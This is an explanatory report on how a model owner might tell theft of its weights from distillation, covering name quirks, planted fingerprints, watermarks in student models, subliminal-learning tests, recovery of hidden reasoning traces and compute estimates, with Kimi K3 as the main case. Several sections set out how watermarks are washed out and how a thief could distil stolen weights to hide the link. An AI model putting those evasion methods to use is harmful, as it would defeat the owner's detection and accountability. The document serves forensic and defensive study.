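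Distillation can also lead a model to call itself by another model's name. A teacher's answers sometimes include its name, and a careless distiller may leave it in, but even removing it may not prevent this. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and deleted every example that named a model or company. Open models trained on the remaining answers still often began to call themselves GPT or Claude, presumably because they picked up the teacher's writing style and already associated it with the name.

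The remaining route is theft. A stolen copy of Claude would call itself Claude until somebody changed that, and the old name might resurface afterwards. But the name is easy to change. In the K3 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told in one line that it was Kimi, and it accepted the name in all ten trials. A thief would probably take such an obvious precaution. Further training can also remove the habit. In a different paper also called *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain asked models about their origins indirectly, through riddles and role play. K2.5 directly gave a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, while its successor K2.6 did so in 11%.

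The wrong name is therefore some evidence that a model learned from Claude's text, directly or through the web, but it hardly helps to tell theft from distillation. The details a model gives along with the name are more useful. When Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the start of K3's replies and let it continue, it produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which customers' programs use to select a version of Claude. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, the real Claude models never give these identifiers when describing themselves. A stolen copy would probably describe itself as the original does, so this quirk is slight evidence against theft. K3 could have learned the identifiers from records of API requests or from public code.

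The evidence from writing style is mixed. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its replies with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11% for K3. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when asked which model wrote a text, attributed nearly every K3 text to Claude. It recognised earlier Kimi models much better, so Kimi's style had apparently moved towards Claude's. The second result is probably the better guide to overall style, because the first comes from a few hand-picked phrases in unusual scenarios. Both results fit distillation, which Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Moonshot announced that it would publish K3's weights, and comparing them with Claude's would be far more informative about theft than K3's statements about itself.

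### Which quirks discriminate best

A quirk is useful evidence of theft if a stolen copy would probably have it and a model with any other history probably wouldn't. The table gives rough expectations, not measured rates.

| Quirk | Independent training | Distillation | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common wrong answer | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| The owner's name | Possible | Likely unless the rival removes it | Likely unless the rival removes it |
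| Several of the owner's rare mistakes | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| A secret reply to a secret prompt | Almost impossible | Unlikely | Likely unless further training erases it |
| Invented facts known only to an unreleased version | Almost impossible | Almost impossible without access to that version | Likely if the thief took that version |

A planted fingerprint, a secret prompt that triggers a set reply, works like an invented map entry. If the reply is eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so an unrelated model would almost never produce the right one. A model distilled from the original wouldn't normally learn the reply either, because its maker would have no reason to send the secret prompt. A distilled model may infer the name "Claude" from Claude's style, but style gives no clue to a random string. However, a service that relays prompts to the original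 model would also give the right reply, and a thief may have erased the fingerprint from a stolen copy.

Facts trained only into unreleased versions can rule out more explanations. Suppose a developer trains an internal version of its model on the biography of an invented botanist, then removes the biography from the version it sells. Customers never see it, so neither distillation from the public service nor a relay can explain a rival model that reproduces it. If each internal version has a different invented biography, a match also shows which version leaked, and so roughly when and from which group of people.

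The owner would still have to exclude other leaks. Companies often give outside testers early access to a model, and a tester's saved conversations could end up in somebody's training data. A thief might also have taken the training documents rather than the weights, as could in principle have happened with the bamboo-slip data. If anyone publishes the botanist's biography, later models may learn it from the web, as Rand McNally could learn of Agloe from a shop sign.

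## Can distillation be recognised, and can it be told from theft?

If a rival's model calls itself by the wrong name or makes the same mistakes as the owner's model, that may suggest it learned from the owner's model, but the owner can test for this more directly. It can hide a statistical pattern in the text it sells and look for that pattern in the rival's output. It can also distil student models from its own model and check whether the rival's model behaves like them.

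These tests can give good evidence that a model was trained on the owner's text. It is harder to tell whether the rival bought that text or generated it with stolen weights.

### How a watermark reaches a student

A watermark influences how a service picks each token. In a widely used design, a secret key and the last few tokens split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the service favours green tokens. The split changes at every step, so readers don't notice it, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are green, and the share is higher in marked text.

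A student trained on marked text learns some of this preference, so its own text contains slightly more than 50% green tokens even though its operator adds no watermark.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, base a test on this effect. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect's output doesn't depend on the secret key. If a share g of n sampled tokens is green, the p-value is at most

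p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 10,000 tokens, a green share of 51% gives 0.14, which is not significant, and 52% gives 0.0003.

A stronger watermark is easier for a student to learn but makes the teacher's answers worse. The ordinary design raises the score of every green token equally, including tokens that make little sense in context. Xu and colleagues instead concentrate the changes on tokens that a student is likely to learn, which they estimate with a small "proxy" for the student. If the proxy gives a token probability q and all the green tokens together probability L, the token's score changes in proportion to q(1 − L) if it is green and −qL if it is red.

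Suppose the proxy assigns probability 0.6 to "so", 0.3 to "thus" and 0.1 to "hence", and only "thus" is red. L is then 0.7, and the changes are +0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and +0.03 for "hence". If the proxy assigned nearly all the probability to one token, as it might for a digit in a sum, all the changes would be close to zero.

Xu and colleagues distilled a teacher with 7 billion weights into Llama-3.2-3B, using school maths problems and a different model as the proxy. From the students' text alone, the test detected 55% of 100 students trained on marked text and wrongly flagged none of 100 trained on unmarked text. With the ordinary watermark, it detected 24%. However, the teacher solved only 67% of the problems with the fingerprint at this strength, compared with about 80% with a weaker fingerprint. A company would be unlikely to sell such a degraded model to all its customers.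 Xu and colleagues expect companies to use the fingerprint only when answering requests they already suspect. A student may then also train on unmarked text and carry a fainter trace.

### A fainter mark and a more sensitive test

*Watermark Basins* mostly uses watermarks that leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so they shouldn't make answers worse. According to the paper, Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026. A model distilled from an earlier Claude model would not carry this watermark.

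The null hypothesis is that the suspect's text on a chosen subject contains no information about the owner's key. The owner has its model answer the same 512 prompts under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys it has never used. It then calculates how the weights of a small probe model would have to change to make each set of answers more likely. Most of this change reflects the subject and the format, so the owner removes the components that also appear in the output of 43 unmarked models. It treats the suspect's text the same way and ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes resemble the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 0.001.

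The researchers trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on worked maths solutions from a teacher model with 14 billion weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test, which counts favoured tokens, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had learned little maths.

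A rival can hide the mark fairly easily. In the three-token version, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked. Further training on unmarked reasoning about code and science also reduced detection to about chance, although reinforcement learning did not. A rival can also rewrite the teacher's reasoning before training on it. Moderate rewriting cut detection from 100% to 33% in the one-token version, at a 5% false-positive rate, and to chance in the three-token version. Students trained on the rewritten text were also better at maths than those trained on the original.

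The owner must also guess what kind of text the rival copied, because the watermark may not show up on other kinds. Student models that had learned maths from watermarked text showed almost no watermark when the researchers tested them on ordinary conversation.

The nominal false-positive rate is also correct only on average over randomly chosen keys. An owner may use one key for a long time, and some keys happen to resemble text from unmarked models. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of unmarked cases, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about a quarter. An owner should therefore measure the rate for its own key on unrelated models before accusing anyone.

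The service adds these watermarks when it picks tokens. They are not in the weights, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with ordinary software gets unmarked text. The exception is when the owner has trained the model on its own marked text, because the model may then have learned the mark as any student would. Otherwise, the mark in a rival's output is evidence that the rival used the owner's service, either to train a student or as a relay. A relay's text would carry the mark at full strength unless the relay reworded it. The mark doesn't rule out theft, because the rival could also have stolen the weights and trained the copy on text from the service.

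### Testing for distillation without a watermark

Chen and Du's test needs no planted signal. They used stand-in models to learn how distilled and independent models behave. They had the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, write out its reasoning for 500 questions, then trained 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on that reasoning and 50 on reference answers, each using a random half of the questions. The test mainly measures how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning, token by token.

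A single question says very little. Suppose the distilled stand-ins give the teacher's tokens an average log probability of −0.50 on one question and the independent ones −0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. If the suspect scores −0.50, the log of the likelihood ratio is

0.06² ÷ (2 × 0.10²) = 0.18,

so the score is only about 1.2 times as likely for a distilled model. This is close to what Chen and Du found. On one question, a distilled model predicted the teacher better than an independent one about 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

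The test adds up these logs over all the questions. In the example, 500 questions would give a total of 90. The questions are not independent, because a model that predicts one piece of reasoning well tends to predict others well too, so this total does not make distillation e^90 times as likely. Chen and Du therefore rank the suspect's total among those of the 50 independent stand-ins. The lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, and every distilled suspect reached it.

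The test wrongly flagged none of the 50 independent models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. More seriously, the independent models learned only from reference answers, not from another company's model, so the trial doesn't show whether the test would clear a rival that had distilled a different teacher.

The trial favoured the accuser in other ways. The suspects were trained in the same way as the stand-ins, and the test questions came from the suspects' own training data. Chen and Du envisage an owner getting such questions from its logs, but the owner would need to know which requests came from the rival. The test still detected suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning, but their scores moved towards those of the independent models. For a frontier model, training dozens of stand-ins could also be very expensive.

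A stolen copy would probably predict the teacher's reasoning even better than a student does. An owner could therefore add a third group of stand-ins, made by training its own model further, and see which group the suspect resembles most. Nobody has published such a trial.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need logs. The investigator must have the student's weights but only needs to be able to query the teacher, so the method cannot test a rival that keeps its weights private. It uses the student's weights to construct inputs, then compares how the two models respond to them. Shi and colleagues tested it on models that classify or generate images, so its accuracy on language models is unknown.

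### Could subliminal learning reveal shared weights?

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that distillation can pass on a preference through lists of numbers. The researchers instructed a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write the lists. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained an ordinary copy of the same model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

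The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student were different models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other and apparently came from the same checkpoint. In a smaller experiment, a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating outputs that had nothing to do with digits, but only if it started from the same random weights as its teacher.

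A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount v. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv. The overlap of this direction with v is

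v · JᵀJv = |Jv|²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitation moves the student towards the teacher or at least not away from it. If the two models started from different weights, the difference between their outputs no longer points back to v, and there is no reason for the hidden trait to follow.

This suggests a test for theft. The owner would give its own model a harmless preference, have it write lists of numbers, and train the suspect model on them. If the suspect model picked up the preference but unrelated models trained on the same lists did not, it would probably share weights with the owner's model. The owner could run this test without seeing the suspect model's weights if the company offering it lets customers train a private version through an API, as some companies do.

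Nobody seems to have tried this on a suspected copy. The calculation covers only one small training step, while a thief may have trained the stolen model extensively. Even identical models did not pass on every preference reliably, so a negative result would be weak evidence against theft. A positive result could also mean that both models descend from the same public model. The owner should use number lists rather than ordinary prose, because a trait that shows in a teacher's style can pass between unrelated models. For example, models trained on other companies' everyday answers have begun to use the wrong company's name.

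The effect does not help identify ordinary distillation, because a student that started from different weights than the teacher would normally inherit none of these hidden traits, however much of the teacher's text it was trained on.

### Open models and hidden reasoning

Many companies show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, partly to prevent distillation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026), often called the "Stolen Thoughts" paper, reported that outsiders could recover the hidden traces of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An appendix examined whether open-weight models had learned from such traces.

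In their main test, they took the first 1% of a reasoning trace from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, put it at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning, and let K3 finish the reasoning and write its answer. They counted the words and short phrases that K3's answer shared with the start of Opus's answer to the same question. If K3 had trained on Opus's reasoning, a few familiar words might be enough to make it continue in Opus's style.

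The control was Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. The table gives the average overlap on 30 difficult exam questions, half of them in science and mathematics.

| Model answering | Source of the opening words | Subject | Overlap without them | Overlap with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Science and maths | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
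| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Science and maths | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Science and maths | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |

K3 moved towards Opus on 29 of the 30 questions, which is very unlikely to be chance (the p-values were about 0.00002 or lower). Two other measures gave evidence against both K3 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both were much better than Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at predicting recovered text from Opus and from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A short opening from Opus made both models' reasoning more like Opus's, and an opening from Sol did the same for K3. Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change.

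Panfilov and colleagues say that these results cannot establish distillation, because they used few questions, the recovered traces may contain errors, and they did not control how other companies ran the open models. Joachim Schaeffer, a co-author, told The Stack that there was "no proof", though the results were consistent with distillation (*Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*).

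The control also does not fully rule out that K3 is simply better than Inkling at continuing in whatever style it is given. Panfilov and colleagues checked this by giving K3 openings from Inkling, which made little difference. But in science and maths, K3's answers already overlapped with Inkling's more than they ever did with Opus's, so the overlap had less room to increase. A better control would be a capable model that certainly never trained on Opus and whose ordinary answers are about as different from Opus's as K3's are.

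An investigator should look at both a model's ordinary overlap with the suspected source and how much that overlap changes when the model is given the source's openings. *GPT-5.5 Pro の推論を“先に見せる”と、他モデルはどれだけ寄ってくるのか* (technews, 2026) summarises a follow-up test, posted by the GitHub user wsxiaoys in September 2026, that used openings from GPT-5.5 Pro. It reports that overlap with GPT-5.5 Pro's answers rose from 17% to 35% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, but only from 31% to 36% for K3. The smaller rise doesn't make K3 less likely to have been distilled from GPT-5.5 Pro, because its ordinary answers already overlapped almost as much as Qwen's did with the openings. The overlap for an exact stolen copy might hardly rise at all, since the copy would already reason like the original.

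By that standard, the results for K3 fit distillation better than theft. Without the opening words, K3's answers resembled Opus's less than Inkling's did, which would be surprising if K3 were a stolen copy that had not been heavily retrained.

A distiller could acquire much of a model's way of reasoning from what the service openly shows, so a resemblance to hidden reasoning doesn't show that someone recovered the hidden traces either. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, an answer and optionally a summary. Where the real traces are available, the reconstructions overlap strongly with them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries expanded by another model did about as well as students trained on the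 full hidden traces.

These findings weaken an argument an owner might otherwise use to prove theft. If customers could never see the hidden traces, a rival model that closely reproduced them must have come from someone with the weights or access to the company's internal systems. For the models that Panfilov and colleagues studied, a paying customer could also be the source. The argument may regain some force for newer models. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even then, the argument would work only if the rival's model reproduced details that nobody could reconstruct from the summaries.

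### When a thief distils the stolen copy

The hardest case is a thief who privately distils the stolen model into a new network and offers the public only the new network. The new network's weights show no link to the owner's. If the thief started from a public model, a comparison of weights would correctly identify that model as the ancestor, and the thief could present that result in court as proof of innocence.

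Suppose a customer and a thief put the same questions to the same version of a model, with the same instructions and settings. Apart from any watermark, the answers they collect will be statistically identical, and so will the students they train on them. No test of a student can then reveal which of the two trained it, so an investigator has to look for something available only from the weights or only from the service.

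The table shows what to expect from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Distilled from the service | Stolen copy in use | Distilled from a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the owner's weights | No | Yes | No |
| Similar answers and mistakes | Often | Yes, unless disguised | Often |
| Watermark added by the service | Often faint, sometimes undetectable | No | No |
| Pattern trained into the weights | Possibly, but faint | Yes, unless erased | Possibly, but faint |
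| Heavy use in the owner's logs | Usually, perhaps through resellers | None needed | None needed |
| Knowledge from an unreleased version | No | Yes, if the thief took that version | Only if the thief's questions brought it out |

Detecting the service's watermark in a student model is strong evidence that the student was trained on the service's output and not on unmarked text from the stolen weights. At the rates *Watermark Basins* reports for the one-token mark, detection is 79% likely in the first case and 0.1% likely in the second, a ratio of 790, though the real ratio could be much lower for an unlucky key. Failing to detect the mark favours private distillation from the stolen weights by a factor of only about 4.8 (99.9% to 21%), or 1.8 for the three-token mark. If the service's customer rewrote the text before training, that failure is hardly evidence at all.

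Missing API traffic has similar limits. Suppose the owner would notice a large distillation campaign 70% of the time. Finding none would then be about 3.3 times as likely if the rival had distilled a stolen copy as if it had distilled the model through the API. But finding none would be just as likely if the rival had trained its model independently as if it had distilled a stolen copy, so the missing traffic is useful evidence of theft only after other tests have shown that the rival's model learned from the owner's.

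How suspicious it is to find no distillation traffic also depends on how much the rival copied. The student models in *Watermark Basins* each learned from only 1,900 worked solutions, few enough requests to go unnoticed among those of ordinary customers. A rival that seemed to have copied the owner's model across many subjects would probably have needed far more text. Finding no such traffic would be more suspicious in that case, if the owner can account for all its large customers and resellers. The rival could still have bought conversations that other people had with the model.

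Dates can provide stronger evidence. If the rival finished training before the owner's model went on sale, it can't have distilled that model through the public service. The owner would have to show that the similarities are specific to the new version and not shared with an earlier one that was already available. It would also have to rule out early testers and leaked text as sources.

A thief also sees the model's full probabilities for every token, while services return at most a few. Training on full probabilities teaches a student much more per token, including how the teacher ranks unlikely words. A student trained this way might therefore match the owner's model on rare words more closely than any student trained on text alone could. An owner could check this by training students of both kinds and comparing them. The idea is untested, and it would work only if the suspect's service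 returned some probabilities or the suspect model's weights were available.

The most promising evidence is something the owner put only into versions it never released. An invented biography is a poor choice because the student would learn it only if the thief happened to ask about that person, and a thief training a student to program would mostly ask about programming. A statistical pattern that affects all of a model's text would be more likely to reach the student. The owner could train each internal version to use the green tokens of a different secret key more often, then test a suspect's text against all the keys. Because the pattern would be in the weights, it would appear even when the thief ran them with different software.

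If text from a rival's model matched the key of an unreleased version, neither the public service nor independent training could explain the match. It would show that the rival's model had learned from that version's output, but not necessarily that the rival had the weights, since an employee might have copied internal documents or code that the unreleased version had written. The method would also share the weaknesses of other watermarks, since the thief could rewrite the text or train the student further on clean data. Nobody has shown that such a watermark would survive both the theft and the distillation of a frontier model.

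A thief who distils the stolen model into a student model gives up part of the theft's value. The student will probably be somewhat worse than the stolen model, and the thief must pay to generate the text and train on it. Starting from a public model is cheaper but limits the student to that model's size and design. Starting from random weights avoids this limit, but the thief must then pay for pretraining, which is most of the cost of building a model honestly.

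## Can a model be too capable for the computing power its maker is known to have?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, even if the model is distilled from a stolen one. A thief who runs the stolen weights skips the training and needs only enough chips to serve customers. An accuser may therefore argue that a rival lacked the computing power to train a model as capable as the one it is running.

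The accuser estimates the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and predicts how capable a model trained with that much compute should be. If the model is much more capable than predicted, the accuser treats this as a sign of outside help. This requires little access to the rival's service, since benchmark scores are usually public. But the estimate and the prediction both have large errors, and outside help can take many forms.

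### Two estimates of training compute

The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the weights used for each token, because the others add no computation. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model that has a trillion weights, uses 32 billion of them per token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all the weights would give a figure about 31 times too high.

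A second estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve. Utilisation is often 30% to 50%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The developers of Olmo 3 used up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for about 47 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the total is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^24 for the main stage of pretraining, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens. The chip estimate should be the higher of the two, because the 47 days included two shorter stages and the developers did not always use all the chips.

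Outsiders usually have to infer these figures for a closed model from prices, speed or reports of chip purchases. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, grades its compute estimates by their likely error. It expects "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

The formula also covers only pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training text with other models, and estimates often omit this compute.

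### From compute to expected capability

An accuser can predict capability by fitting a trend to models whose training compute is roughly known. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits such a trend to the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person takes to do it. On that trend, a rival's model trained with a hundredth of the owner's compute should manage tasks only one twenty-fifth as long. If it managed tasks as long as the owner's model does, it would be performing as if trained with a hundred times the rival's compute.

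Alibaba's Qwen2 72B breaks the trend in the same analysis. It used roughly as much compute as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods, so the trend cannot separate the effects of the two.

The trend in capabilities can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers began to release reasoning models. An accuser who relied on the older trend would have found many legitimately developed models suspiciously capable.

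Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. If a model used S times less compute than an older model of equal ability, average progress would take log S ÷ log 6 years to produce that reduction.

| Compute shortfall | Time for average progress to close it |
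|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 15 months |
| 30-fold | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 31 months |

A rival that matches a 15-month-old model with a tenth of the compute is therefore making ordinary progress. Matching a new model with a tenth of the compute is more surprising, because the rival's methods would have to be ten times as efficient as the owner's. But even that tenfold gap could be an error in the compute estimate if the estimate is only "likely" by Epoch AI's standards.

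### Overestimates of the frontier

Outsiders can also get the comparison wrong by overestimating how much compute the leading models needed. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

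backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the limit includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates, reconsidered an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. The new guess involves about a quarter as many operations but half as many chips. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit ones. A count of operations therefore says little about hardware unless the accuser also knows the precision. Nesov also notes that Kaplan referred only to most models, so Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest at the time of Kimi K3's release, may have used more.

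Suppose a rival used 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model that outsiders thought had taken 3 × 10^26. The gap would appear to be tenfold. If the leading model actually took a quarter of that estimate, the gap is only 2.5-fold, or about six months of average progress.

An owner can avoid this mistake because it knows how much computing power its own model took to train. It also knows how efficient its own unpublished methods are, but it doesn't know how efficient the rival's are.

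### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as leading American models, and reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. Many people thought the figure was far too low, but it covered less than they assumed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. This includes only the final training run, not salaries or earlier research and experiments.

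A company's total spending on research computing can be much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI compares the two for several companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It matches each period of reported spending to models released about three months later, since companies pay for computing before release. An investigator could use the same financial accounts to check whether a rival had spent enough to train its model.

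DeepSeek's reported figures for V3 are consistent with one another. The model uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The chips would therefore have run at about 34% of their peak speed, which is ordinary. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported its figures honestly, but it shows that the reported chip hours could have been enough to train the model.

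NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits "the true cost of the data" that they say DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models. Buying that data would add little to the total. At $10 per million tokens, which OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output in late 2024, ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, under 2% of $5.6 million. The objection is stronger if the true cost includes what the American companies spent developing the models that generated the data. DeepSeek's methods would then explain less of V3's capability, but its count of chip-hours could still be right.

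The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled for V3 and its reasoning model R1. Most of these, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3, so they could have contributed only to later versions, not to the run that cost $5.6 million.

The dispute is about where DeepSeek got some of its training data and how it described its costs. The low price is not evidence that DeepSeek had anyone else's weights.

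### Kimi K3's compute and chips

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 beat the other models in the company's tests on most measures.

Moonshot did not at first disclose how many weights K3 uses per token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave an estimate of 50 billion, which would be right if K3 used the same share of its weights as of its experts, 16 out of 896. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the real number is 104.2 billion. Applied Compute, a company that has trained K3 further, explains most of the difference. Only about 49 billion of the active weights are in the low-precision part of the model, which consists of expert layers. The rest are in parts such as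 the attention layers, which process every token. An outsider who used the early estimate would have put K3's training compute at about half its true value.

The formula also needs the number of training tokens, which NVIDIA lists as undisclosed. The table shows the result for three possible token counts, starting with K2's. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Training tokens | Operations | Compared with K2 | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run |
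|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3 times | 3,100 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6 times | 6,000 |
| 60 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 times | 12,000 |

Pretraining K3 would have taken 10^26 operations only if Moonshot had used about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as for K2. Its pretraining compute was therefore probably below the limit Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. That isn't strong evidence of a surplus, since some of those Claude models may have used no more compute than K3.

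The table leaves out post-training, which was extensive. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot built nine specialised teacher models and distilled their skills into K3. It also reports 51.2 million sandboxes, temporary virtual computers in which the model practised tasks or was tested.

Moonshot says that K3 turned compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which is not an extraordinary claim. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3, and the average rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated would have given a sixfold gain in that time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Moonshot's apparently covers pretraining, while Ho and colleagues' estimate is based on benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training.

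Other companies can check part of the gain by training small models with and without the changes Moonshot has published. One of these changes, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change needed 20% less compute to match an ordinary one, a 1.25-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the other changes must account for a further factor of two. Other companies can't test the effect of Moonshot's training data, because it remains secret.

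Less is known about the chips. US export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the most advanced ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". After K3's release, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it lacked computing power. That suggests it was short of chips for serving customers, but it doesn't show how many it had used for training.

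In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad and of distilling Fable 5. The subjects listed for *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) suggest that the chips were from Nvidia's GB300 line. Processors of that generation are roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so about 2,400 of them could have pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. Moonshot could also have split the work between restricted and permitted chips, or rented time from other companies.

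If the chip allegation is true, it weakens any argument that K3 was too capable for Moonshot's computing power. The more chips Moonshot had, the less help it would have needed from other models. Moonshot could have done both things Kratsios alleged, but anyone who cites K3's capability as evidence of one has to allow for the other.

### What a surplus can and cannot distinguish

Surplus capability could come from theft, distillation, hidden chips, better methods or a faulty estimate. A high score doesn't show how a company achieved it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, which runs a leaderboard that K3 topped, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese companies only distil American models, but K3's ranking supports neither this view nor the accusation.

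Theft and distillation are particularly hard to separate this way. If, for illustration, a tenfold surplus appeared in 90% of cases where a company ran a stolen copy and in 60% of cases where it distilled heavily, finding one would raise the odds of theft relative to distillation by a factor of only 1.5.

An investigator could conclude more from a more extreme shortage of chips. Moonshot recommends running K3 on a group of at least 64 chips. At 40% utilisation, 64 H100s would take about 23 years to pretrain K3 on 30 trillion tokens. A company that had never had access to more chips than that could run a stolen model of K3's size but could not have trained one from random weights, with or without distillation.

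It could, however, have started from someone else's published model. Gordon reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding model, Composer 2. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its model Inkling. Both companies benefited from computing that Moonshot had paid for, without needing to steal anything. A company with very few chips could also be relaying requests to a better model. An investigator would have to rule out both explanations before treating the shortage as evidence of theft.

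Pretraining loss might help narrow down where a model's surplus capability came from. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before any post-training, and Kaplan says it is a good predictor of how strong the model will be after pretraining. If a rival's pretrained model had an ordinary loss for its compute but the finished model was unusually capable, the extra capability probably came from post-training, as it often does in distillation. An unusually low loss would point to stolen weights, more compute than expected or better pretraining methods.

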